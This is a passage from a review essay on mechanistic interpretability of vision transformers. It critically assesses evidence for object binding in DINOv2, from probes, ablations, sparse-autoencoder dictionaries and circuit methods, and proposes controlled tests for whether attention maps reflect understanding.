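Researchers have no derivation that predicts how an ordinary ViT should group its patches, so they look for the grouping with trained probes and then disturb it to see what changes. A probe can predict with 90% accuracy whether two patches in DINOv2 belong to the same object. The evidence that DINOv2 uses this information is much weaker and comes mainly from one experiment, in which scrambling the information raised the training loss by 9%. The experiment had no control to show whether another disturbance of the same size would raise the loss as much.

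### What a probe can and cannot show

A probe can recover a property that the model does not use. The probe's accuracy can also be misleading, because the probe may have learned the task from its training labels, using vectors that do little more than identify the input.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They trained probes to label words with one of 45 parts of speech, using vectors from the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it appeared. Nothing about language predicts these labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which label. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

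$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control, a selectivity of 4.5. The network's high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo, because the network could learn almost any labelling of the words. Probes that multiply two vectors can memorise too. One such probe scored 89.0% on a task about grammatical links between pairs of words and 82.4% on the control.

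*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a standard check. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that control accuracy measures only the probe, because the model's vectors may themselves contain what the probe needs for the random task. Either way, a control task can't show whether the model uses a property.

### A probe for "same object"

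Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to decide whether two patches belong to the same object. Cognitive scientists call this kind of grouping object binding. The best probe was quadratic. For patch vectors x and y, it computes

$$P(\text{same object})=\sigma\left(x^{\top}Wy+b\right)$$

where W is a learned symmetric matrix, b is a learned number, and σ converts the result to a probability.

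A linear probe does poorly because it gives each patch a score and adds the two scores. Suppose patches of one dog have the value 1 and patches of another have −1. Pairs from the same dog add up to 2 or −2, and mixed pairs add up to 0, so no single threshold separates them. Multiplying the values gives 1 for every same-dog pair and −1 for every mixed pair.

The scenes came from ADE20K. In the large DINOv2, the quadratic probe outperformed the others from the middle layers on and reached 90.20% accuracy at layer 18 of 24. It also did better than a probe that first assigned each patch to a class, such as "car", and then compared the classes. The table gives each model's accuracy at its best layer, with layer depth scaled from 0 to 1.

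| Model | Accuracy (%) | Depth of best layer |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, small | 86.7 | 1.00 |
| DINOv2, base | 87.5 | 0.82 |
| DINOv2, large | 90.2 | 0.78 |
| DINOv2, giant | 88.8 | 0.77 |
| Supervised, large | 84.2 | 0.39 |
| CLIP, large | 82.9 | 0.65 |
| MAE, large | 76.3 | 0.13 |

Most pairs of patches belong to different objects, so a baseline that always answers "different" scores 72.6%. A simple threshold on the distance between two patches scores 77.16%, which is higher than MAE's result. Li and colleagues conclude that a model acquires object binding through particular kinds of training rather than from its architecture alone. They say the signal is present in DINO, but the only DINO-family models they tested were versions of DINOv2.

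The study included neither a control task nor a test on an untrained network. The MAE result partly fills this gap, because the same kind of probe, trained with the same labels, gained only 3.7 points over the "different" baseline on MAE. This suggests that the probe can't learn the task from just any patch vectors. A proper control could involve sorting patches into types by appearance, assigning each type to a random group, and training the probe to decide whether two patches belong to the same group.

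### Telling apart objects of the same kind

A probe could score well on ordinary scenes by recognising that one patch shows a car and the other a tree, so Li and colleagues tested whether DINOv2 distinguishes individual objects using an image of two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In early layers, the probe grouped patches that looked alike, including parts of the cars and the boat. In the middle layers it mostly grouped patches by individual object, and in later layers it increasingly grouped all the red cars together. Patches in matching places on identical cars differ only in position, and information about position, measured with other probes, declined sharply around layer 21. Li and colleagues suggest that the network uses position to separate objects and later discards it.

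They also argue that the grouping occupies only a few dimensions of the patch vectors. Using four copies of the same car, they subtracted the first car's patch vectors from the matching vectors of each of the other three. The differences formed three clear clusters, one for each of those cars, along the three directions in which they varied most. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the centres of three clusters always lie in a single plane, so three well-separated clusters would show up in a few dimensions whatever the model did. The cars were also in different places, so position information alone could produce the clusters.

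Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, used the same kind of probe to test how distance affects its answer. For DINOv3 and objects of at least 64 patches, the probe's average probability for "same object" fell from 0.74 for patches less than three steps apart to 0.50 for patches 22 to 32 steps apart. Accuracy on same-object pairs fell from 97.5% for the smallest objects to 61.6% for the largest. The probe was also 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes, even after Singal matched the pairs for distance. The 90% figure therefore combines many easy decisions about neighbouring patches with much less reliable ones about distant parts of large objects.

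But appearance and distance don't fully explain the grouping. Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, trained probes on images of two identical blobs. They then rotated the patches or shuffled their places within a blob, which broke the outlines but kept the colours and the area each blob covered. Probe accuracy fell in most cases but stayed well above chance, so the grouping depends partly on continuous contours. They also identified attention heads, mostly in the first four layers, that respond when a contour continues from one patch to the next. Replacing the outputs of the five most responsive heads with their averages often lowered the probe's accuracy more on whole blobs than on scrambled ones. These heads evidently help produce the grouping information, but the experiment measured the probe's accuracy, not the effect on the model's own output.

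### Does the grouping affect what the model does?

Li and colleagues looked for evidence that the model uses the grouping by comparing the probe's scores at one layer with the attention weights at the next, in an image with two identical cars. The correlations were 0.163 and 0.201 in two middle layers, so the scores account for about 3–4% of the variation in attention. They write that the signal "actively guides attention", but a correlation can't establish this. Nearby patches often belong to the same object, and heads may attend to them simply because they are near.

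Their ablation is a more direct test. At layer 18 of the large DINOv2, they used the probe's matrix to extract what they call the binding part of each patch vector, then shuffled these parts among the patches. They measured the effect on DINO's image-level training loss and trained new linear layers to segment ADE20K scenes from the altered features.

| Binding parts shuffled | mIoU by class (%) | mIoU by individual object (%) | DINO loss |
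|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.14 | 35.14 | 0.6182 |
| Half | 41.03 | 31.39 | 0.6591 |
| All | 39.20 | 28.19 | 0.6749 |

The fall in the segmentation scores is further evidence that the model contains the grouping, since the scores measure what a newly trained layer can extract. The loss is more relevant to whether the model uses the grouping, because it depends on DINOv2's own output. It rose by 9%, which is consistent with later layers relying on the grouping.

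It would also rise if they relied on anything else the shuffle moved. The probe's matrix can draw on every direction of the patch vector, so the binding part may include information about category, texture or position. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they assume binding can be cleanly separated from other features. They needed a control that shuffled an equally large but unrelated part of each vector, much as Lin and colleagues shrank random directions when they tested the noise template. Without one, the 9% could reflect general damage to the vectors.

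In the opposite experiment, they used hand-drawn masks to replace each patch's binding part with the average for its object. The score for individual objects rose from 35.14 to 37.02, but the score by class fell slightly, to 43.59. The gain is hard to interpret because the masks added information about the correct answer to the features.

Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Objects as Addresses*, ran an intervention with a suitable control. They studied an attention head in layer 10 of the base-size DINOv2 and found that part of each patch's query directs attention to a certain region of the image, largely regardless of what is there. For patches of the same person, this tends to be the same region, even when one patch shows the person's head and the other a leg. In 215 photographs of several people, the researchers took a patch on person A and replaced this part of its query with the same part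 from a patch on person B. They then calculated the share of the patch's attention that went to B minus the share that went to A.

Before the change, the difference was −0.50, so the patch attended mainly to its own person. Afterwards it was +0.22. Random changes of the same size that left the favoured region alone gave −0.49. This is good evidence that the head uses the information to keep individuals apart. But the change had less effect in later layers, where two heads still favoured person A. Their averages moved from −0.36 to −0.25 and from −0.28 to −0.24. The researchers didn't report any effect on the model's final output.

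The [CLS] token seems to receive only part of the grouping information. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, define binding as information about which features occur together. A scene with a red square and a blue circle has the same colours and shapes as one with a blue square and a red circle, but different objects. If O lists the objects present and Z is the model's representation, the binding information is

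$$I(O;Z)=H(O)-H(O\mid Z)$$

the uncertainty about the objects minus the uncertainty that remains once Z is known. The patch tokens together contained nearly all of this information, but [CLS] contained less than half. Huang and colleagues estimated the amounts with probes, and an imperfect probe tends to underestimate them, so [CLS] may contain more. The model could also use the grouping to work out a summary that no longer records it.

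Other models can also use the object grouping, as with Object-DINO's effect on captions. *Lost in the Slots* (2026) reports that separating a scene into objects improves the reasoning of language models that receive visual tokens, and that these models still fail mainly in the language part.

### Comparing the probe with the maps

Models rank differently on the same-object probe than on the quality of their attention maps. Walmer and colleagues found that MAE's [CLS] maps outline objects about as well as DINO's, yet the probe nearly fails on MAE. The probe scores 84.2% on the supervised ViT, even though that model's late-layer maps are poor. Taken at face value, these results mean that map quality is not a reliable guide to how much grouping information a model contains.

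However, the two studies are not directly comparable. Walmer and colleagues tested base-size models on PartImageNet, whose photographs usually have one main subject, while Li and colleagues tested large models on crowded ADE20K scenes. To line up the patch grids, Li and colleagues also enlarged the images for models other than DINOv2. At least for CLIP, they then cut the enlarged images into smaller crops, so patches in different crops could not exchange information. The probe also has to separate each object from the others, while an attention map only has to separate the foreground from the background.

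Sabri and colleagues provide a better comparison because they tested base-size versions of eight models on the same photographs. They compared pairs of patches from one object with pairs from two objects of the same category, and matched the distance and direction between the patches so that neither category nor relative position could distinguish the two kinds of pair. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a same-object pair ranks above a different-object pair. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

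The table shows their results on 1,414 COCO photographs alongside the earlier ones. "Attention" ranks pairs of patches by how strongly the two patches attend to each other in a head chosen on other images, and "features" ranks pairs by how similar the two patches' vectors are.

| Model | Late [CLS] maps | Same-object probe, large models (%) | AUC, attention | AUC, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
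| DINO | Good | Not tested | 0.608 | 0.586 |
| MAE | Similar to DINO | 76.3 | 0.765 | 0.610 |
| Supervised | Poor | 84.2 | 0.625 | 0.594 |
| CLIP | Poor | 82.9 | 0.746 | 0.611 |

MAE ties with DINOv3 for the highest attention score of the eight models. It also clearly contains information about which patches belong to the same object, so it is not an example of a model with good attention maps but no object grouping.

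It is less clear why the probe didn't detect this. Apart from a normalisation step, an attention score is a quadratic function of two patch vectors, so a quadratic probe should be able to learn something similar. Singal also found almost no signal in the large MAE, with an AUC of 0.54, although that test used only one layer. Model size and the mixture of pairs may both matter. In an ordinary scene, many pairs come from objects of different kinds, which helps a model whose features distinguish kinds well. Walmer and colleagues found that MAE's features were among the worst at distinguishing kinds and the supervised model's were among the best. Running the probe and the matched test on the same copy of MAE, with the same pairs, would show which explanation is right.

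The supervised model is a better example of the opposite case, but only if grouping is defined loosely. The probe's accuracy stays roughly level across the model's layers, including the late ones where the maps deteriorate. But the attention score of 0.625 is low, so much of the probe's 84.2% accuracy may come from recognising kinds of objects rather than separating individual objects. CLIP is a stronger example because it separates individual objects well even though its late maps are poor.

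The original DINO is the clearest example of good maps without this kind of grouping. Its last-layer maps are far better than the supervised model's, but it separates objects of the same category slightly less well (0.608 against 0.625). A map that highlights two zebras against the grass can have a high IoU even if the model doesn't represent which leg belongs to which zebra. A model can therefore be better at either mapping or grouping individual objects without being better at the other, but the evidence for this comes from DINO and CLIP, not from the pair of models that first suggested it.

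### Tests based on human perception

Researchers can also test grouping through choices, as psychologists do with people. In the early twentieth century, Gestalt psychologists described how people group separate elements into wholes, such as marks that are close together or continue a line. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, looked for similar effects in MAE using the Kanizsa illusion, in which three discs with wedges cut out seem to form the corners of a triangle that isn't drawn. In colour pictures of one attention head's activations, the triangle appeared only when the wedges lined up. As with the CRATE pictures, the researchers selected the head.

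Their main test, DiSRT, is an odd-one-out task with three images. One is an ordinary photograph and the other two are synthetic versions with similar local textures but a scrambled layout. For a model, the researchers compare the final feature vectors and choose the image with the largest average distance from the other two:

$$D_i=\tfrac12\sum_{j\neq i}\bigl(1-\cos(F(I_i),F(I_j))\bigr)$$

Suppose the photograph has a similarity of 0.5 with each scrambled version, and the two versions have a similarity of 0.7 with each other. The photograph's distance is then 0.5 and each version's is 0.4, so the model's choice counts as correct. Random guessing would be correct a third of the time.

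For comparison, 32 people completed 16,800 trials. They saw the three images for 0.8 seconds and then had 1.2 seconds to answer. Most supervised models did worse than people. MAE and CLIP models did much better than the supervised ones, and some outscored people. DINOv2 did clearly worse than MAE and CLIP. This ranking nearly reverses that of the same-object probe, where DINOv2 comes first and MAE last, but like the maps, it places MAE above supervised models. The supervised ViTs scored almost 100% in some early layers and lost much of this ability in later ones, much as their maps worsen.

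Fine-tuning on classification lowered the score of every pretrained model tested. In one fine-tuned convolutional network that had been pretrained like MAE, keeping only the strongest 20–30% of activations in certain layers raised the score from 69.8 to 94.6. The network had evidently kept some sensitivity to layout, even though its final features no longer showed it.

DiSRT measures sensitivity to layout, which is narrower than Gestalt grouping. Li, Wen and colleagues describe this sensitivity as a necessary condition for such grouping, and call their evidence correlational. A model could pass by detecting that two of the images are synthetic, especially since the researchers stopped the synthesis after 10 steps instead of 100 to save time. For human participants, they added trials with two mirrored photographs and one scrambled image, so that looking for a natural photograph would give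 the wrong answer. Reporting the models' scores on those trials would show whether the models rely on this shortcut.

In other comparisons, different models match people best. *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* used people's judgements about objects in natural scenes and found that models trained with DINO's objective matched them best. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, compared 45 models with people on four tasks, including counting series of coloured points and recognising silhouettes. Several commercial models agreed with people much less than their accuracy on standard benchmarks would suggest. A model can therefore reach the right answer without grouping the image as people do, so good performance on a task that seems to require grouping is only indirect evidence that the model uses grouping.

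## What does a mechanistic account of a vision transformer look like?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network by what each part computes and how the parts combine to produce the output. Researchers test such an account by running only the parts it names and checking how much of the model's behaviour remains. For ViTs, the best accounts recover most of a classifier's score for the correct class, and researchers have used them to correct models' mistakes. None yet explains how a ViT forms object outlines, partly because they simplify or skip the step that moves information between patches.

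### A segmentation map from the classifier

The logit lens, one of the simplest mechanistic tools, applies a model's final classifier to vectors that the classifier normally never receives. *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (Joseph, 2024) tests it on a supervised ViT, whose classifier usually takes the [CLS] vector and gives each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes a score, or logit. Joseph instead applied the classifier to every patch token and labelled each patch with the predicted class. In a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, the cat's patches were labelled "cat" and the toilet's "toilet", so the result looked like a segmentation map with class names.

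This map supports only the claim of presence. The model classifies from [CLS] alone, so changing the patch tokens after the last layer could not change its answer. Some of the labels were also wrong, such as "bagel" for the centre of a green apple. *Decoding Vision Transformers* reports more generally that the logit lens can capture only a limited amount of a ViT's visual representation.

A related method is more closely tied to the output. As Joseph notes, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt split CLIP's final image vector into contributions from different image tokens, and obtained better masks than earlier methods that had no training on outlines. But like an attention map, these contributions show which tokens the model used, not which parts of the photograph the information came from.

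Joseph's post also includes an experiment that tests whether the model uses a head's output. Overwriting what a single last-layer head passed to [CLS] changed the model's answer from "tabby cat" to "Border collie". This identifies one part of the model that affects the answer, but the post lists the full set of steps for telling cats from dogs as an open problem.

### Features, sparse autoencoders and circuits

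Single neurons are often poor units of explanation because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis is that a model represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in the space of token vectors. Researchers call such a direction a feature, or a concept.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that searches for these directions. In a common version, it turns a token x into a long list of activations z, keeps only the k largest, and tries to rebuild the token from them:

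$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z+b$$

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and training adjusts the matrices and the offset b to bring x̂ close to x. Suppose the features point along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), b is zero, and k is 1. The token (2.0, 2.1) activates the three features by 2.0, 2.1 and 2.9. The SAE keeps only the third and rebuilds the token as about (2.05, 2.05). If the third feature meant "fur", a person could describe this token with that word and the number 2.9.

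A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and connections that is enough to produce a particular behaviour, such as recognising zebras. The parts can be neurons, SAE features, attention heads or whole layers.

### A dictionary of 32,000 concepts

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the final-layer tokens of the base-size DINOv2 with registers, using 1.4 million ImageNet photographs. The SAE represents each token with 8 of 32,000 concepts and accounts for over 88% of the variance in the tokens.

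They then examined which concepts matter to linear probes trained on DINOv2's tokens for three tasks: classifying images, segmenting scenes and estimating depth. Because the probes are linear, a concept's average contribution to the score for class c is simple to calculate:

$$\varphi_{k,c}=\mathbb{E}[z_k]\,(d_k\cdot w_c)$$

Here z_k is the concept's activation, d_k its direction and w_c the probe's weights for that class. A concept with an average activation of 0.2 and a dot product of 3 adds 0.6 to the score on average.

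The 50 most important concepts for segmentation on ADE20K were all active along object contours or other boundaries, for objects as different as animals and towers. Their directions were also more alike than those of random concepts. Fel and colleagues conclude that segmentation relies "exclusively on boundary detectors". That seems too strong, because a linear probe labels each patch using only the concepts active in that patch. Patches in the middle of an object must get their labels from concepts that are active away from the boundary.

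For many classes, the top few concepts used for classification included one that was active nearly everywhere *except* on the object. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" concepts. They ran the model on thousands of randomly masked versions of a photograph and recorded each concept's activation. The Elsewhere concepts depended most on the object itself and disappeared when it was removed. Fel and colleagues interpret this as a kind of negation ("the object is present, but not in this patch"), but acknowledge that the concepts may simply spread evidence about the object over other tokens.

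Elsewhere concepts show that heat maps in general can mislead. A heat map of an Elsewhere concept for a rabbit would highlight the grass around the rabbit but not the rabbit itself. Someone might conclude that the model was relying on the grass, when the activation depended on the rabbit.

The dictionary is an incomplete account of DINOv2 in two ways. Its importance scores explain probes that researchers trained afterwards, not DINOv2's own output. Wider coverage of the variance also does not guarantee equal coverage of the behaviour, so the 88% figure applies only to variance. For example, the noise pattern in DINOv3's keys accounted for most of their variance but only hindered object discovery.

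### Replacing the model with a readable one

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to follow the computation from layer to layer. They trained SAEs on the tokens at each layer of a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2, and labelled about 6,600 features by hand. Features in early layers mostly responded to simple properties such as colours and lines, while features in later layers mostly responded to objects and their parts.

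Their replacement model is a graph whose nodes are SAE features, with links between features in adjacent layers. Each layer also has an error node containing whatever its SAE failed to reconstruct. To estimate how much a feature u affects the class score m by way of a later feature d, they multiply three quantities:

$$I(u\to d)=\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u-u')$$

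where u′ is the feature's median activation. If u is 0.5 above its median, each unit of u adds 2 to d, and each unit of d adds 3 to the score, the link's importance is 3. The algorithm selects the most important features in the last layer, then those in the layer before that affect them most, and continues back to the first layer.

For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit starts with features for green, adds features for round shapes at layer 6 and round fruit at layer 8, and reaches a feature specific to Granny Smiths at layer 9.

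Kim and colleagues define faithfulness as the share of the class score that the circuit C recovers:

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where G is the full graph and ∅ is the empty circuit. If the full graph scores 10, the empty circuit 2 and the circuit 9, faithfulness is 7/8, or 87.5%. The table gives their averages for 1,500 ImageNet photographs, in percent.

| Measure | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
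|---|---|---|---|
| Score recovered by the circuit | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| Score recovered by random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Score lost without the circuit | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.7 |
| Score lost without random features | 78.1 | 90.1 | 84.4 |
| Fall in later features when earlier ones are removed | 54.5 | 54.8 | 53.8 |
| The same fall in random circuits | 35.6 | 33.9 | 31.1 |

The first comparison is good evidence that the method finds features that matter. The second is much weaker evidence, because removing random features also eliminates most of the score. The last two rows test the links between features. Removing a circuit's features in one layer lowers the activation of its later features by a little over half, so the later features must also depend on something outside the selected features.

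The percentages also average over circuits of many sizes. Kim and colleagues draw and interpret circuits with only three features per layer, and the averages don't show how much of the score such small circuits recover.

Kim and colleagues' most practical test dealt with spurious correlations, in which a property often accompanies a class but doesn't define it. ImageNet's freight cars, for example, are often covered in graffiti, and the circuit for one freight car photograph contained a graffiti feature alongside features for containers and wheels. They found misleading features of this kind in seven classes, using one photograph per class, and removed them from the model.

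They then measured how well the class score separated photographs of the real object from photographs with only the misleading property. The average AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy barely changed (84.9% to 84.8%). SpuFix, an existing method that analyses all the training images of a class, reached 0.917. The circuits gave about four fifths of SpuFix's improvement from far fewer images. This is evidence for the claim of use, since removing a named feature changed the model's behaviour in the predicted direction.

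It also partly answers a commenter on Joseph's post, who argued that mechanistic interpretability had not yet done anything useful and should be able to outperform existing methods on some task. The circuits were useful here, but the existing method did slightly better.

### Circuits made of connections

A list of important features doesn't show how information travels between a model's components. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for circuits of connections between attention heads and MLPs. Their method, Vi-CD, begins with pairs of photographs, such as one of a zebra and a copy in which an image-editing model has replaced the zebra with plausible background.

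Vi-CD runs the model on both photographs and mixes the results. Connections in the circuit carry their values from the zebra photograph, and all others carry theirs from the edited one. If a component receives 3 and 2 from two earlier components for the zebra photograph, and 1 and 0 for the edited one, keeping only the first connection gives it 3 + 0 = 3 instead of 5. The method tests the connections one at a time and drops those that make little difference to the zebra score.

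Żukowska and colleagues measured faithfulness as the circuit's accuracy on photographs of its own class. In a supervised ViT, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections classified these photographs almost perfectly. The best earlier method, which they adapted from work on language models, needed about ten times as many connections for similar accuracy.

A circuit could reach 100% accuracy trivially, by producing "zebra" for every photograph. Unions of circuits could also tell pairs of classes apart, however, which counts against that explanation. The edited photograph also keeps the real background, so the model still receives any clues from the savannah through connections outside the circuit. The circuit therefore explains only what the visible zebra adds to the model's answer.

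Circuits for the same class also varied with the photographs used to find them, with an overlap (IoU over connections) of 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 82. Żukowska and colleagues attribute the variation to redundancy, meaning the model has several routes to the same answer. Some of it could be noise, since each circuit came from only 128 photographs. Either way, a circuit is one sufficient set of connections and may not be the only mechanism.

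Stronger evidence comes from an intervention on CLIP, which can misclassify a photograph if someone adds a written word to it. The researchers found circuits for this effect and, at the components involved, subtracted the direction that the added text produced. With large text, this reduced the share of photographs misclassified as the written word from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on photographs without text fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. When the text ran along the border, these misclassifications fell about as much, but accuracy dropped from 57.1% to 49.9%.

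They chose the strength of the correction to remove 90% of the errors, so the size of the reduction is not itself a finding. The small loss of accuracy is more informative, and so is the control, in which applying the same correction to an equal number of connections outside the circuit didn't have this effect. There is no such control for DINOv2's same-object signal.

### Objections to sparse autoencoders

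The first two accounts assume that SAE features are real units of the model, but training an SAE twice on the same data can produce different features. Fel and colleagues addressed this with an SAE that restricts each feature to a mixture of real token vectors, which makes the features more reproducible. Reproducible features could still divide the model's information in a way that the model does not.

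A more basic concern is that an SAE might do well on common measures without learning much. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with versions in which one half kept its random starting values. When probes could use five features, the partly random SAEs scored only 3–8% lower. The measures were designed for language models, but the result is a reason to run the same control on vision models. Kim and colleagues' comparison with random circuits doesn't replace this control, because both kinds of circuit used features from the same trained SAEs.

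Human ratings are some evidence that SAE features are interpretable. In Kim and colleagues' blind comparison, 16 people without experience in the field rated SAE features as more interpretable than neurons at every layer. But Colin and colleagues' study of DINOv2 features showed that people's confidence that they understand a feature can be misleading.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested explanations of features by how well they predicted activations. A language model received written descriptions of image patches, along with a feature's activation on each, and proposed what the feature represented. A language model then used that explanation to predict the feature's activations on other images. The explanation's score is the correlation between predicted and true activations, and a user study supported this score as a measure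 of interpretability.

This score did not correlate with the usual measures, such as reconstruction error and sparsity, and those measures did not correlate with one another. So a sparse dictionary that reconstructs the tokens well may still be hard to understand.

Reconstruction error is a separate problem because what the reconstruction leaves out may affect the model's output. Kim and colleagues keep the error as an error node, which preserves the output but means that a circuit can depend on something nobody can interpret. Their circuit for a feature that responds to the left side of objects includes an error node.

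Another response is to use transcoders, which imitate a computation instead of reconstructing a vector. A transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts its output from a limited number of active features. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained a version for CLIP that also uses features from earlier layers. It typically explained 89–95% of the variance in the MLPs' outputs, and could replace the MLPs in later layers without reducing classification accuracy. The fit was worst around layers 7 to 9 of 12, close to the relative depth at which the same-object probe worked best on a larger CLIP model. The method may therefore be least accurate in the layers where grouping is clearest.

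A closer imitation of a model can also be harder to interpret. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied transcoders to CLIP and DINO and allowed 1,024 active features at a time, compared with 8 in Fel and colleagues' dictionary.

Fel and colleagues themselves question treating concepts as independent directions. Their dictionary had clusters of similar concepts, and a few position-related concepts were active almost everywhere. They propose instead that each token is a sum of several mixtures, such as a mixture of animal types plus a mixture of positions. Attention could produce such sums, because a layer adds the weighted averages from its heads. They also prove that the mixtures generally can't be recovered from the final tokens alone, so researchers would need signals from inside the network, such as the attention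 weights.

### Does any account explain the outlines?

The existing accounts explain a few early steps. Kim and colleagues traced a curve detector in the supervised ViT back to simpler features. Colour-contrast features combine into line detectors, which combine into curve detectors, much as in older convolutional networks. Tartaglini and Lepori described attention heads that respond to continuing contours. These heads could be a next step, but nobody has shown that they use such curve detectors.

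There is also evidence from the output end of the network. Fel and colleagues' boundary concepts show that DINOv2's final tokens mark contours. When the team removed the directions that encode position, the colour pictures of the tokens changed little, so position alone doesn't produce the object shapes in those pictures. Rawlekar and colleagues identified which heads contain information about objects. These results describe where the information is and what form it takes, but not how it got there.

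The middle of the account is missing. It would explain how contour fragments come to enclose a region, how the patches inside it come to have similar vectors, and why [CLS] then attends to those patches. Current methods are poorly suited to finding this out. Kim and colleagues average each feature over all patches, which discards the information about which patches belong together, and they track attention only indirectly, through gradients. Vi-CD switches a connection on or off for all patches at once. Transcoders replace the MLPs, but attention is what moves information between patches.

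A practical reason for these simplifications is that a base-size ViT with 197 tokens and 144 heads has about 5.6 million attention weights for a single photograph, far too many for anyone to inspect.

The closest work on segmentation itself concerns language models that accept images. In *From Drop-off to Recovery*, Wu, Kim and Akata (2026) trained probes to segment images at each stage of such models, from the vision encoder to the language model. They also blocked attention between tokens to test whether attention gradually refines the visual information. Blocking attention in the same way at each layer of DINO could show the layer at which patches of an object start to depend on one another.

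Researchers might also make the problem manageable with a less drastic simplification, averaging features separately over the object's patches and the background's. This would keep object and background distinct while adding few nodes. Kim and colleagues' method can already trace the activation of a chosen feature instead of a class score. If researchers adapted it to trace the attention from [CLS] to the object, the resulting circuit would explain the map itself.

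## Which measurements would separate understanding from an attractive map?

A map is evidence of understanding only if it supports predictions that could turn out wrong. The claims of presence, use and mechanism lead to different predictions, so each needs its own test. For five prominent cases, researchers have never run most of these tests, including several that would take little effort.

Published standards deal mainly with mechanism. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a book on the theory of deep learning, requires an explanation to identify particular parts of the model, show how they combine, predict new examples, and remain accurate when someone intervenes on those parts. By this standard, attention maps and probes are clues, not explanations. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) similarly asks for explanations that people can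 understand, test in controlled experiments, and use to make precise changes to a model's behaviour.

Neither standard specifies what score a segmentation map should beat. The table therefore includes both published tests and new proposals, labeled in the last column.

| Claim | Quantity | Control | Result against the claim | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | IoU of masks from a fixed read-out | Untrained network, centred mask, mask from a noise image | Score no higher than the best control | Published controls, newly combined |
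| Use | Output with only the highlighted patches, and without them | Region of equal area | Same effect as the control | Published deletion tests, with a proposed choice of region |
| Mechanism: intervention | Share of changes to the grouping signal with the predicted effect | Unrelated directions or parts of equal size | Control has the same effect | Published |
| Mechanism: prediction | Share of new images on which the account predicts the model's behaviour | A simpler account | Simpler account predicts as well | Published principle, proposed images |
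| Mechanism: recovery | Share of the output that the named parts reproduce | Random parts of equal number | Share below the one stated in advance, or no better than random | Published |

### Opposite maps from the same computation

Finding information in a patch doesn't show how the model uses it, because two models can give the same answers and produce opposite maps. Suppose a dog patch holds the number 1, attention copies it to [CLS], and the classifier classifies 1 as "dog". In a second model, the patch holds −1 and attention reverses the sign. Both models output "dog", but applying the classifier directly to the patch gives 1 in the first model and −1 in the second, so the dog is bright on one map and dark on the other.

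Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, found such reversals in real models. They applied the logit lens to each model and counted the photographs in which the object's patches scored higher for the correct class than the background did. In a standard ViT-B/16, the object scored higher in 98.4% of photographs. The figure was only 6.4% for a model with the same architecture trained with SAM, an optimiser that looks for solutions that tolerate small changes in the weights, and between 2.0% and 4.3% for the original CLIP models. All the classifiers were accurate, so a reversed map was not a sign of a poor model.

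DINOv2 with registers scored 97.9% at base size, 41.1% at large size and 96.8% at giant size, so a good map from one model doesn't guarantee a good map from another, even within the same family. Schaffer and colleagues also proved that a one-layer toy transformer can carry out the best possible classification rule with infinitely many sets of weights, some of which give normal maps and others reversed ones. The proof concerns maps made by decoding patches, not attention maps, but it shows why the computation can't be identified just from a map that matches the object.

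### Testing for presence

The presence test starts with a read-out that the researcher fixes in advance. If the read-out uses a single head, the researcher should choose the head, layer and threshold on one set of photographs and report the score on another. The researcher can also average over all heads, which leaves no head to choose.

The score should then beat those of an untrained network and a centred mask. The untrained network shows how much of the score comes from the architecture and the read-out. The centred mask shows how much comes from people's tendency to centre objects in photographs. On a 14 × 14 grid, a centred mask of 10 × 10 patches has an IoU of 0.64 with a centred object of 8 × 8 patches. If the object moves three patches to the right, the IoU drops to 0.41. Reporting a separate score for photographs with off-centre objects would make the test harder to pass by guessing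 the centre.

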